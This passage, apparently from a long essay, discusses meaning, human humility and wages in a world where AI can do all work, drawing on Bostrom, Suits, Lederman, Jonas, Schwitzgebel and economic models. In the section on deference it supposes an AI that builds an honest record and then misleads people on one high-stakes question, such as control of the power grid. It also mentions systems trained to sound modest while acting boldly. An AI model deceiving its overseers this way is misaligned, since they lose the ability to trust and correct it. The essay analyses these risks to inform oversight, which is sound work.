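Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the things people have to do, such as earning the rent or brushing their teeth, give life its shape, as an exoskeleton holds an insect together. Without them, people might become "contented pleasure blobs". Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, an article in the Independent, reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure, which he thinks critics underrate. The second is rich experience, of beauty for example, and the third is activity for its own sake. The fourth is artificial purpose, as in golf, where a player adopts an arbitrary goal and a rule against carrying the ball to the hole. The fifth is "sociocultural entanglement", as when someone makes a gift by hand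 for a person they love.

These answers get stranger as the demands get stricter. In *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the reviewer considers a person who insists on making a real difference to somebody. Bostrom's solution is that someone else could arrange to be sad unless this person climbs Everest, so that the climb would help. The reviewer rightly finds this gimmicky, since the other person could have skipped the arrangement. A better example in the review is a grandmother who hoped that her descendants would remember her, because only a descendant can grant that wish.

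Philosophers disagree about whether a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Hammerton reports that on Thaddeus Metz's theory it does, so life in Bostrom's utopia would lack something that meaning requires. Bostrom replies that people could find meaning in loving and appreciating what is good, which his utopia would give them more chances to do. Hammerton accepts that this theory is plausible but complains that Bostrom never defends it against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how much beauty or pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

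This gap matters less if the utopia also ends a great deal of suffering. Bostrom thinks getting rid of bad things might be reason enough to want such a world, and the parents of a child with leukaemia would surely give up a good deal of purpose for a cure. But that is a reason to accept the loss, not evidence that games and beauty would replace what people had lost.

### Suits's argument for games

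The idea of artificial purpose goes back to Suits (1978), in *The Grasshopper*, a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the idle insect of Aesop's fable. Suits defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner's goal is to reach the finishing line, and cutting across the grass would be quicker. Runners accept the rule against it because without the rule there would be no race. His argument about utopia runs roughly as follows:

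1. In Utopia, machines meet every need at once.
2. So nobody has to do anything as a means to something else.
3. People still want something difficult to do.
4. Any difficulty they take on is unnecessary, and they take it on by choice.
5. So whatever they strive at is a game, and playing games is the ideal of existence.

On this definition, a physician who diagnosed patients in Utopia for the pleasure of it would be playing a game, and so would a scientist or someone who built a house by hand. That makes the claim less frivolous than it sounds, because utopians could keep most of today's serious pursuits. The first half of step 5 follows from the definition, but the second half doesn't, because whatever remains after everything else has gone need not be the best thing in life. Love and listening to music would also remain, and neither requires an obstacle.

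Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort, in *Utopia and the meaning of life*, read Suits's Utopia as a device for thinking about how to live. On this reading, the lesson is that people should look for challenges, which is easier to defend, partly because it is good advice whether or not anyone builds superhuman AI. But Innis, in *Philosophy and the play of life*, quotes Suits's phrase "the life most worth living", which is a much stronger claim than that challenges are good for people.

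The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that Suits's games would either be like ours, and eventually bore people with endless time to master them, or be games that nobody can yet describe, which nobody can aspire to play. The boredom objection is weaker than it seems, because people could move from one game to another, and a machine's solution to a game might be far too complicated for a human to learn.

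The Astral Codex Ten reviewer has a different worry about sport. If scientists understood genes and training completely, a computer could calculate in advance how much every weightlifter would lift, and the winner would be whoever missed the fewest training sessions. That would spoil the competition for rank, but the effort would lose much less of its value, because most marathon runners already know they won't win.

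Near the end of Suits's dialogue, the Grasshopper himself has doubts. He has a vision in which some utopians want other people to need what they make. They can't bear the thought that their lives are merely games, so they persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones.

### Lederman on discovery and needed work

Lederman, a philosopher who grew up revering scientists, shares that wish in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. About once a week he feels dread at the thought that machines will do all the work. He compares today's great mathematicians to Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, the last heroes of polar exploration, because nobody can be the first to see a place that someone has already seen.

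Yet he comes to think that being first doesn't matter in itself. If historians learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had been worse, because Fleming saved the patients and the alien didn't. The example supports this view, but it doesn't fit AI very well because the alien kept the drug to itself. An AI that discovered a drug would also cure the patients, so a scientist like Fleming would have nobody to save.

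Lederman deals with that loss separately. He calls work that meets other people's needs "service", and thinks it is good in itself as well as for what it achieves, so a world without it would lack something real. But he denies that such a world would be worse on balance, partly because he thinks most jobs are bad. His example is Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who cycled to Tibet, took up "lying flat" and reading philosophy, and became a hero to overworked young Chinese people. He also finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it takes away someone's chance to be a hero.

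He still thinks grief would be reasonable. In the Italian valley where his wife's parents live, the local dialects are dying out, along with their separate words for chestnuts at each stage of drying and cooking. The old people mourn the dialects but don't want to go back 50 years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

Lederman therefore agrees with Suits more than his dread suggests. He thinks Suits is "surely right" that people get purpose from projects they choose, though he prefers to call them "artificial projects" because some, such as a polar expedition, are not really games. They disagree about whether anything valuable would be lost. Suits considers playing games the ideal, so the end of useful work would only make room for it. Lederman thinks even a much better world would lack a good that no game supplies. He also expects love, friendship and art to matter more than games, and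 thinks shaping one's own character would remain a real purpose that no machine could take over.

Lederman disagrees with Bostrom about care. Bostrom suggests that loving parents might one day leave their child's care to a robot because it would never lose its temper. Lederman finds this a hard question but suspects that the value of people looking after one another could outweigh their doing it less well than robots. He is probably right about small things, such as a slightly late supper, but few parents would accept the same reasoning about surgery.

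Games also don't address Lederman's deepest worry. He understands enough of modern science to feel part of a common effort, and fears that a superintelligence's work would be as foreign to him as his own is to a cockroach. Good explanations might help, since plenty of people who can't follow an immunology paper still feel that a new vaccine is partly humanity's achievement. But other humans made that vaccine, and people might not feel the same about a machine's work.

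Lederman believes love, friendship and art would "more than compensate" for the loss of work. Hammerton's complaint about Bostrom also applies here, because Lederman doesn't explain how he weighs these against that loss.

### Whether people would only want what was left

A suspicious reader will say that people in such a world would praise games and friendship because they had nothing else. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. In the standard example, which Jon Elster made famous, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour, but its contentment without them isn't evidence that they were.

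Lederman's essay shows why the objection is hard to avoid. He treats his attachment to useful work as a product of his upbringing, and expects a future culture to correct it. But the children of that culture would also owe their contentment to their upbringing, so if upbringing discredits his preference, it discredits theirs too.

The best reply is that much of reprioritisation isn't sour grapes. A fox that eats figs because it can reach them, while still thinking the grapes are sweet, isn't deceiving itself. Neither is the physician who spends her time with her children while still believing that medicine mattered. People who mourn useful work haven't talked themselves into thinking it was worthless. People also valued friendship, music and sport long before machines could take over their work.

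That reply works for people who remember the old world, but less well for their grandchildren, who might have no chance to compare. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopian technology doesn't operate, and the Astral Codex Ten reviewer imagines farms there where people would go hungry if the corn failed. If people could live in such places for a few years and most came home saying they preferred the new life, their preference would deserve more trust. The test would be imperfect, because a farmer who can leave at any time doesn't depend on the harvest as a medieval peasant did.

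The objection is strongest where somebody could have prevented the loss. Citizens who gradually lost their influence over government might come to see politics as a dull hobby, and their indifference would make it harder to notice that anyone had wronged them. So it may be wise to stop caring about being the best diagnostician, but people should be much more suspicious if they stop caring about having a vote.

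### Income, time and security

One reader of Lederman's essay feared that many people who lost their jobs would be too worried about food and shelter to think about meaning, and Lederman agreed that distribution was the more important question. Another thought that academics might be able to build their lives around projects they chose themselves, but that most people couldn't. Lederman replied that academics are often worse at this because they love their jobs. Neither he nor that reader offered systematic evidence, though a third reader reported four contented years of retirement with films, books and video games.

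The market won't supply the money by itself. It pays for results, which machines would produce more cheaply, and it rarely pays anyone for playing the cello as an amateur or visiting a friend. (Economic models address how much people would still pay for human work.) The best reply is that AI able to do all the work could produce enough for everyone, so the question is who receives the wealth. State pensions already support millions of people who no longer work. But pensioners feel they have earned the money, and they are protected by living in states that still need workers and taxpayers. Gradual disempowerment would remove that protection.

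Greater wealth might not give people much more free time either. Bostrom recalls that John Maynard Keynes expected people to be four to eight times richer within a century and to work very little. Bostrom roughly estimates that people work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of the gain on consumption, much of it to keep up with their neighbours. If an hour's work produced five times as much as before, someone on a 40-hour week could keep the same standard of living by working 8 hours. Working 30 hours and consuming 3.75 times as much fits Bostrom's account better. If people still cared as much about rank as they do now, they could be secure and free from work but miserable because their neighbours had more.

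Rapid change would make reprioritisation harder. Lederman thinks that people who built their identity around work would suffer most and that their children would cope. A 55-year-old radiologist who lost her profession within five years would have little time to learn how to live differently. Reprioritisation is therefore a more convincing response for a society over two generations than for a person over a few years.

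### Schools, recognition and tools that leave tasks to people

A government that wanted reprioritisation to succeed would have to pay people an income whether or not they were looking for work. If it made them keep applying for jobs that machines did better, they would have neither useful work nor the freedom to find other things to value. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies would make the income less dependent on each year's budget.

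Bostrom wants a culture that "emphasises enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness and efficiency", and Cuthbertson reports that this would mean overhauling the whole school curriculum. Children would learn to converse, play an instrument and enjoy nature as seriously as they now learn algebra. These schools would still have to teach the checking skills that guard against stagnation, though few pupils would choose to learn them for enjoyment.

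Public recognition would have to come from somewhere other than a career. One national prize in a country of 50 million goes to one person a year. If the same people belonged to 50,000 choirs, allotment societies and football leagues, each with an annual award, one in a thousand would win something every year. The awards would mean something only if the members cared about them. Officials can't make them care, but they can pay for halls and playing fields, and give people who care for others the sort of honours that now go to successful executives.

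Toolmakers could deliberately leave some tasks to people. A composition program might point out a clumsy passage but leave the rewriting to the user. But a diagnostic system that withheld its answer so that the physician could enjoy the puzzle would put her patients at risk. A reasonable rule is to leave a task to people only when those who would suffer from their mistakes have agreed.

Often no special technology is needed. Climbers can already hire a helicopter, as the Astral Codex Ten reviewer notes, but everyone knows that this doesn't count as climbing Everest. Bostrom's technology-free zones would rule out rescue for those who want real danger. The reviewer asks what should happen if someone falls into a crevasse, changes their mind and shouts for help. It would be safer to keep the rescue service and have climbers who use it forfeit the achievement.

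A handmade gift or a friend's letter keeps its value only if the recipient can believe that the giver made it. Protecting relationships is therefore a reason to fund reliable ways of showing who made what and to forbid machines from posing as people. Both measures would be useful long before anyone had to plan for utopia.

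## Humility: the arguments for accepting a lesser place

People can be humble towards AI about their status, their judgement or their ambitions. Humility about status means admitting that humans are not the most intelligent beings. Humility about judgement means often deferring to a machine's judgement because it is more reliable than one's own. A physician who no longer takes pride in her diagnoses still has to decide what to do when a machine contradicts one of them, and her decision depends on how far she accepts that the machine's judgement is better than hers. Humility about ambition means refraining from building what people cannot govern.

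A person can have one of these kinds of humility without the others. An engineer who is sure that superintelligence would outthink everyone may want to build it quickly for that reason. A minister who wants to ban it because she thinks nobody could govern it may still trust her own opinion over any machine's.

### Freud's three blows

Arguments for humility about status usually start from Freud's short paper *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (1917), in which he tried to explain why people disliked his theories. He thought the reason was emotional. In his view, people begin by loving only themselves, later direct some of that love to others, and never give up self-love completely. He believed that humanity as a whole also has a self-love, which science had wounded three times.

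Freud called the blow from Copernicus cosmological, the one from Darwin biological and his own psychological. He thought the cosmological blow hurt because people had taken the Earth's central position as a sign of their own dominance. He considered the most painful blow to be his own claim that "the Ego is not master in its own house".

Freud's list is self-flattering, since it places him beside Copernicus and Darwin. He also treats disbelief in psychoanalysis as a symptom of hurt pride, which makes the theory hard to argue with. The history is doubtful too. In medieval cosmology the centre of the universe was its lowest point, and Galileo felt he had to deny that the Earth was where the universe's refuse collected. Medieval theologians also ranked nine orders of angels above humanity in intellect. Whole societies have therefore lived with the belief that humans were not the most intelligent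 beings in creation, although angels, unlike AI, did not compete with people for jobs.

Similarly, Freud observed that children see no great difference between themselves and animals and aren't surprised when animals talk in fairy tales. He thought people acquired their conceit about being human as they grew up. If so, they might also learn to do without it.

### AI as a fourth blow

Several writers have added AI to the list, as the article on the "fourth decentering" did, but they disagree about what it wounds. The theologian Jackelén (2025), in *Freud would have called AI a ‘narcissistic insult’ to humanity*, calls the new insult intellectual. In the version Worldcrunch published, she considers three ways to soften it. People could rename AI "co-intelligence", deny that it understands anything, or point out that humans have artistic, personal and moral intelligences as well as the calculating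 kind.

Jackelén finds some truth in each but thinks that usefulness will matter more. She gives the example of someone with a massive fear of death whose partner is too affected to help, while an AI assistant gives advice that feels caring. This person is unlikely to mind what anyone calls the assistant or how many intelligences it has. The example is persuasive about that moment, but the person might mind a great deal if they later learned that the company behind the assistant had designed the advice to sell subscriptions. Jackelén's own remedy is to rely on relationships, transcendence, fallibility and responsibility. Valuing fallibility is unusual, but a person who expects to make some mistakes has less to lose when a machine turns out to be right.

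Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr suggest that the fourth blow could be "metaphysical", because AI might also end humanity's monopoly on consciousness, freedom and moral standing. That would be a far greater loss of status than being outperformed. They acknowledge the objection that AI has no subjective experience, which this blow would require, so they leave the matter as a hypothetical question. AI could still surpass human intelligence without such experience.

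In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, the philosopher Bratton describes AI as a "Copernican Trauma in the making" and sorts reactions to it by the stages of mourning: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He counts nearly all regulation and AI ethics as bargaining. His classification has the same weakness as Cambria and colleagues' diagnosis of defensive reactions, since a law can be useful whatever its drafters were feeling.

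Bratton also criticises acceptance, which he says "is in a rush to abdicate" and takes comfort in inevitability. He prefers what he calls "Non-Grief". On this view, today's AI is certainly not the AI to come, and intelligence never belonged only to individual brains, because much of it exists in language and in communication between people. He insists that the trauma does not make humans irrelevant or replaceable. Yet his model of serenity is the scientist James Lovelock, who in his last book was content that the human era of complex intelligence was giving way to something else. It is hard to see how people could be irreplaceable in the development of intelligence if something else is already replacing them at its forefront.

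### Whether human worth ever rested on intelligence

Being surpassed by AI lowers people's standing only if that standing depended on being the most intelligent. Among humans, standing mostly doesn't depend on intelligence. Few people think a hospital should save the cleverer of two patients, and a woman with advanced dementia has the same right not to be killed as a Nobel laureate. If differences in intelligence don't rank people against one another, a machine's greater intelligence is no reason to lower everyone's standing.

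People have often defended farming and animal experiments by appealing to human reason. But if greater intelligence gives a right to use the less intelligent, a superintelligence would have that right over people. Kant's ethics avoids this conclusion by treating reason as a threshold, so that any being able to act on moral principles has full dignity, even if other beings are more intelligent. This protects most adults but does not by itself protect infants. Basing moral claims on the capacity to suffer and enjoy life would protect both. It would also protect animals such as pigs, so people who accept this view may have to change what they eat.

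Mencius and Xunzi, two Confucians among the best-known classical Chinese philosophers, distinguished humans by their moral and social capacities rather than their intelligence. Mencius, writing in the fourth century BC, thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and that a being without such feelings would not be human. Xunzi observed that oxen are stronger than people and horses are faster, but people put both to work because people have a sense of what is right and can form communities. A machine that only reasoned better than humans would not take away anything that either philosopher considered essential to being human.

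Engineers might build machines that rescue children and cooperate well, and then humans would not be unique in these respects either. But compassion is worth no less when others have it too, unlike being the cleverest, which only one party can be. Confucius also preferred people who learned to improve themselves to people who learned to impress others, and those who learn to improve themselves have no reason to stop because a machine knows more.

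Daoist writers were more suspicious of cleverness in general. In the *Zhuangzi*, a gardener waters his plots from a jar and refuses a labour-saving machine because he believes that ingenious devices give people scheming minds. AI's superiority would hardly trouble him, since he never admired cleverness. But his neighbours could reasonably feel differently, because one man with a jar might not water enough crops to feed them.

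### When to defer to a machine

Someone who has accepted a lower status still needs to know when to trust a machine's answer. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a machine does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The machine is right and the person wrong on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of questions, and the person is right and the machine wrong on 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When they disagree, the machine is therefore right in 19 cases out of 23, or about 83%.

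In general, if *h* is the person's reliability and *m* the machine's, the chance that the machine is right in a disagreement is

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + (1 − m)h]

This is above one half exactly when *m* is greater than *h*. So far the calculation supports deference, and a person who overrules the machine out of pride will usually be wrong.

If there is also a one-in-five chance that the machine serves some other aim and answers wrongly, it gives the right answer in only 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of cases, below the person's 80%. When the two disagree, the chance that the machine is right falls to about 44%. The person should then keep their own answer, even though the machine is as capable as before.

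| Chance that the machine serves another aim | Chance that it is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 18% |

A person should stop taking an AI's advice once their suspicion about its aims rises above about 16%. An audit that cut a reasonable person's suspicion from 20% to 5% would therefore change what they ought to do, even if the AI became no more capable. Institutions that want people to take good advice from AI may gain more from finding out what a system's aims are than from raising its score by another point.

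A disagreement is also evidence about the machine. Someone who starts with a 20% suspicion that the machine is dishonest should raise it to about 47% after one disagreement, because a machine that answers wrongly contradicts them more often than an honest one does. If they agree instead, the suspicion should fall to about 6%.

The hostile machine in the example is easier to catch than one would be in practice, because it always answers wrongly and would soon have a terrible record. A more capable system could answer 99 questions honestly and mislead people on the hundredth, which might be whether to give it control of the power grid. Its record would look almost the same as an honest machine's. Good performance on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence of how a system will answer when it, or its owner, has something to gain.

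The 80% is also an average. If the physician's patient is 99% sure that his knee hurts, and people that sure are right 99% of the time, a contrary result from a machine with a 95% record has only about a 16% chance of being right. The calculation also works only where somebody can eventually find out who was right, as when a hospital checks a diagnosis against later tests. No test will settle whether a daughter was right to move her father into a care home against his wishes, and a machine's success in medicine is little evidence of how reliable it would be on that question.

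### Decisions that cannot wait for superintelligence

Even a perfectly trustworthy machine can help only with decisions that are still open when it arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) examines the view that people should leave every problem except alignment to a future superintelligence. On that view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other preparations pointless, while an aligned one would handle the remaining problems better than people could. The view applies humility about judgement to the future, since it holds that people today should not waste effort on what a wiser adviser will soon do well.

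MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. But they see a reason to act now if a problem will arise before AI can help with it, or if the chance to deal with it will disappear early even though the problem itself comes late.

| Matter to decide | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Largely | AI could soon search much faster |
| Nanotechnology | Largely | It will probably come late, though some people should gain expertise now |
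| Settling space beyond the Solar System | Yes, if countries agree not to start | A temporary ban would leave time for better advice |
| Stopping a small group from seizing power | No | AI short of superintelligence could be enough, and the group would then control what came next |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Governments are setting precedents already |
| Educating officials and choosing leaders | No | Both take years, however good the AI |

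The drug example fits the test less well than it seems to, because work done now still helps patients who fall ill before the faster search arrives. But it illustrates the test's purpose, which is to direct effort to work that a later, better adviser could not make up for if we neglected it now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for acting early partly because nobody yet knows who will hold power after superintelligence. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it develops superintelligence first. They think both countries should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. This follows if extra resources matter less the more a country has. For instance, if value rose with the square root of a country's share, and having everything were worth 1, the guaranteed 20% would be worth about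 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. A country that had already won would no longer have this reason to share.

That last point is also the proposal's weakness, because the winner would have every reason to break the promise and might be too strong for anyone to stop. The agreement would need enforcement that still worked after the race, such as shared control of the computing equipment, which would be much harder to negotiate than an exchange of promises.

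MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect conceptual breakthroughs that could overturn how people think about these problems, which is a reason to be modest about any rule made now. They note that the last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Precedents that last that long can preserve mistakes. Early agreements would fit their argument better if they expired after perhaps ten years unless renewed.

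### Jonas on power and foresight

Waiting for a wiser machine makes sense only if people ought to build one. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known argument for holding back from technology whose effects people can't foresee, though he did not discuss superintelligence. Jonas (1972) says in *Technology and Responsibility* that older ethics was concerned with the good and bad in an act itself or its immediate effects. A farmer in Sophocles' time could plough the same earth every year without harming it, and someone who meant well and acted carefully was not to blame for remote consequences.

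The effects of modern technology are vast, hard to reverse and cumulative. Each step changes the situation in which people take the next one, so past experience becomes a poor guide. Jonas concludes that people have a duty to know as much as the scale of their actions requires. They can't fully meet this duty because the power to act grows faster than the power to predict, so "recognition of ignorance becomes the obverse of the duty to know".

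He calls for a new kind of humility on these grounds. People used to be humble because they were small, but he argues that they should now be humble because their power exceeds their ability to foresee and judge what it will do. Unlike humility about status, this doesn't depend on comparison with anything superior, so it would apply even to a civilisation that built a dangerous technology without ever meeting a greater mind.

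Jonas turns this into the principle that people should act only in ways whose effects are compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. He contrasts it with Kant's test of whether someone could will that everyone act on the same rule. A generation could consistently will its own happiness even if that meant there would be no later generations, so Kant's test doesn't rule that out. Jonas admits that the duty to keep humanity going can't be derived from consistency and must ultimately rest on metaphysics. A successionist can therefore reject it without contradicting themselves. Most people will not need the metaphysics, since the interests of those alive now, and of the children they hope for, already count heavily against risking everyone's survival.

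Jonas's principle is meant more for public policy than for private conduct, which suits AI because if a single laboratory held back, a less careful rival might build the system instead. A government could apply the principle by asking developers how people would notice a system going wrong, who could stop it, and which of its effects would be irreversible. A program that reads X-rays would pass easily, but a system that designed its own successors faster than people could examine them would fail until people could keep up.

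Holding back also has victims, including people who die of diseases that a forbidden system would have cured. Jonas's principle gives no guidance on how much risk is too much. Read literally, it would let a one-in-a-billion threat to humanity block a cure for cancer, which can't be right. The principle also depends on what counts as "genuine" human life. Jonas suggests that abolishing death would mean abolishing births, and with them the freshness of people who see the world for the first time. Someone who hopes to live to 300 may not think such a life would be any less genuine. His argument is strongest when the risk is substantial, the harm would be irreversible, and the expected benefit would still be available a few decades later.

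### Humility as a design for machines

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but thinks designers could lower the risk by making the AI itself humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble system would treat its conclusions as possibly wrong, even when the people around it know less. A cautious one would take a small step, wait to see how others react and then reassess. A multilateral one would seek the approval of people, and of AI systems with different designs, before doing anything disruptive.

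Schwitzgebel worries about agents that do whatever they calculate to be best. If an outcome needs only one party's action, a single dissenter can bring it about even if 99% of the parties think it is a mistake. Suppose 20 superintelligences each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging some catastrophic intervention to be beneficial. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a majority must agree, the chance is practically zero. Requiring a majority would offer little of this protection if the 20 systems were copies of one model, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

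His example of humility is a professor who could easily out-argue her students about Kant but accepts that one of them might be right. The example shows that knowledge and humility are compatible, but it is a weaker model for living with superintelligence because the professor still has authority over her students. It would be closer to what people need if the example were a senior civil servant who knows far more than the minister, says so when the minister is wrong, and then carries out the minister's lawful decision.

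Schwitzgebel also draws on Daoism to imagine a superintelligence that values humans as a nature lover values wild animals, without interfering. One reader, Jared Harris, objected that this attitude could turn into preserving humans as scenery or invisibly managing them, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. A nature lover can value deer and still approve a cull. Harris thought the professor's readiness to take a student's point seriously was safer, because it involves a real exchange with the other party.

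Humility in people means accepting that another party is more able, while humility in a superintelligence would mean holding back despite being more able. The superintelligence's humility matters more for safety, but it is harder to secure because customers and generals often want decisive systems, and because a machine could be trained to sound modest while acting boldly. Tests would have to check whether a system holds back even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

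Caution can lead to deaths when the AI is right. A humble AI that had a treatment ready during an epidemic would still wait for human approval, and some patients would die because of the delay. Designers could let such systems act quickly where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and require approval for everything else. They would have to decide where to draw this line before the systems became powerful. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise want early work on the character of AI advisers, which might flatter a politician or encourage the politician to question their own opinions.

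### Whether humility becomes abdication

People who admit that machines judge better than they do might end up with no good reason to overrule them. If the machine is right in 83% of disagreements, every veto is more likely than not to do harm, and a conscientious official would stop vetoing. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold reach a similar worry by considering AI safety. They argue that powerful AI will have to be ethically better than its makers, because humans treat each other and other animals badly. They think giving machines general intelligence means giving them "moral authority, too", and ask whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

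The last step of their argument is not well supported. A hospital wants its pharmacists to be more scrupulous than the average patient, but that doesn't put them in charge of patients' lives. AI could likewise follow high moral standards without having the right to impose them on everyone else.

People often have authority over others who are more able than they are. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more, and voters can dismiss a finance minister who understands the budget much better than they do. These arrangements survive partly because experts sometimes serve other aims, as in the calculation above, and partly because the decisions concern what people want as well as what will happen. Accepting that one is less able therefore doesn't require giving up authority.

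Price and Vold note that losing the freedom to do wrong can be progress, as when societies abolished slavery or banned smoking in restaurants. But people debated those laws before passing them, and a parliament could still repeal the smoking ban, whereas zoo animals have no say in where their fences go. Whether people can change the rules that restrict them matters more than how many choices they lose.

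Price and Vold's example of an AI that allocates money in a health service shows how people might keep that power. They say senior doctors would lose some discretion. If people overruled the AI whenever they disagreed with it, patients would lose most of the benefit, because decisions would be right 80% of the time again instead of 95%. A parliament could leave individual cases to the AI but decide what the system should aim for, which patients may appeal, and when its mandate ends. People would then show humility about individual cases while keeping authority over the rules, which require fewer decisions and allow more time to make them.

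This arrangement can still become the rubber-stamping that Danaher describes. A parliament that renewed the mandate every five years on the AI's own recommendation would have only formal authority. Jonas had a similar fear about controlling behaviour with drugs and electrodes. He thought that people lose some dignity as responsible persons each time they replace a human way of dealing with a human problem with an impersonal mechanism. That is too broad, since traffic lights are an impersonal mechanism and don't reduce anyone's dignity, but it does apply to a legislature that no longer discusses what its health service is for.

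Practice at taking back control would help more than declarations of human oversight. The health service could hand one region's decisions back to people for a month each year, with the AI's advice available but not binding. Some allocations would be worse during that month, and the public should know this in advance. People would find out whether they could still do the work and whether the system gave up control when told to.

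## Economic models of a world where AI can do all work

A health service that ran without AI for one month a year would still have people able to do its work, but it would have no commercial reason to pay them for the other eleven. Economists use models to study what people would earn from work once AI could do all of it. These models can't predict wages in 2050, but they show which assumptions lead to high wages and which lead to collapsing wages.

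### How a task-based model works

In a task-based model, firms divide production into tasks and give each one to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. To serve a meal, a restaurant must take the order, cook the food and wash up. If a person charges $15 for washing up that a machine can do for $5, the owner buys the machine. The worker loses the job, which economists call the displacement effect. But meals also become cheaper, so the restaurant sells more of them and needs more cooks, which is the productivity effect. Wages rise overall if the productivity effect is larger.

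The productivity effect is strong when tasks are complements, meaning that more of one can't easily make up for less of another. For example, a restaurant can't make up for having no cook by washing more dishes. As machines speed up some tasks, people's work on the others becomes more valuable, which helps explain why wages have risen through two centuries of automation. The effect breaks down when the tasks left to people are too few to keep everyone busy.

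### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of numbers takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time.

Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and so on) and L the amount of labour. Korinek and Suh show that labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, only while

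K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

Suppose there are 10 units of capital for each unit of labour. When machines can do 80% of tasks, each of those tasks gets 10/0.8 = 12.5 units of capital, and each of the others gets 1/0.2 = 5 units of labour. Labour limits production, so it is well paid. At 91%, both figures are about 11, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. If the tasks are strong complements, wages peak when machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. Wages can therefore collapse well before AI can do everything, while people still have 9% of tasks to themselves.

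More investment delays the collapse, because it raises K and makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the building of new capital. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that remain. The values in their simulations imply the following:

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth |
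|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| 20% | None, after a collapse |

The 18% figure depends on the values chosen for the model, so it is not a prediction. The important result is that faster automation first helps workers and then hurts them.

Human tasks plausibly have a maximum complexity, because a brain can do only so much computation. If they do, machines eventually become able to do all of them, and wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then fall to about a third of their starting level, while output ends up growing by 18% a year. In a five-year version, wages collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse in that scenario too, but recover from about the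 ninth year, once investment has caught up.

Two extensions have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, labour eventually stops being scarce, even if there are always tasks that only people can do. If AI speeds up research, workers become more productive along with everything else, and wages can rise sharply again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but don't combine them in one model, so it remains unclear how wages would develop after a collapse.

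### Why the cost of computing limits the wage

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, distinguishes two kinds of work. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. "Supplementary" work, which might include hospitality, literature and the work of judges, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

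He shows that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, their fixed number would hold back everything else, so it would be worthwhile to add machines. People may still do some supplementary work entirely by themselves, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

In both cases, the cost of computing limits the wage. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant for an hour rents for $40, no firm will pay the accountant $50. But the wage doesn't fall to zero, because that computing power could be doing something else worth $40. People doing work that AI could do but isn't used for earn even less than the limit, because firms would switch to AI if people cost more. On Restrepo's account, comparative advantage gives people work but doesn't make it well paid, though economists sometimes say it would protect people even if AI were better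 at everything.

The limit on computing power also means that people would earn most from work that AI needs a lot of computing power to do, whether or not humans find it difficult. A roofer might therefore earn more than an accountant.

Cheaper AI need not make workers poorer. Suppose AI can do the farm work for a basket of food for $20, and an accountant earns $40 an hour, which is what AI would charge for her work and enough to buy two baskets. If better software halves the cost of all AI work, her wage falls to $20, but the basket costs $10, so she can still buy two. She loses only if the cost of AI accounting falls faster than the cost of AI farming. Restrepo concludes that some workers could lose badly but that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

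This is less reassuring than it sounds, because his comparison economy has no computing power and uses only labour. Real workers have tractors, offices and power stations, and people in a zone without AI would have to rent these in competition with firms that use it. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation also equals the wage in an economy without machines. This counts as a collapse because workers today earn far more, thanks to the capital they work with. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other scarce resources limit output, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

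### The same income from a larger economy

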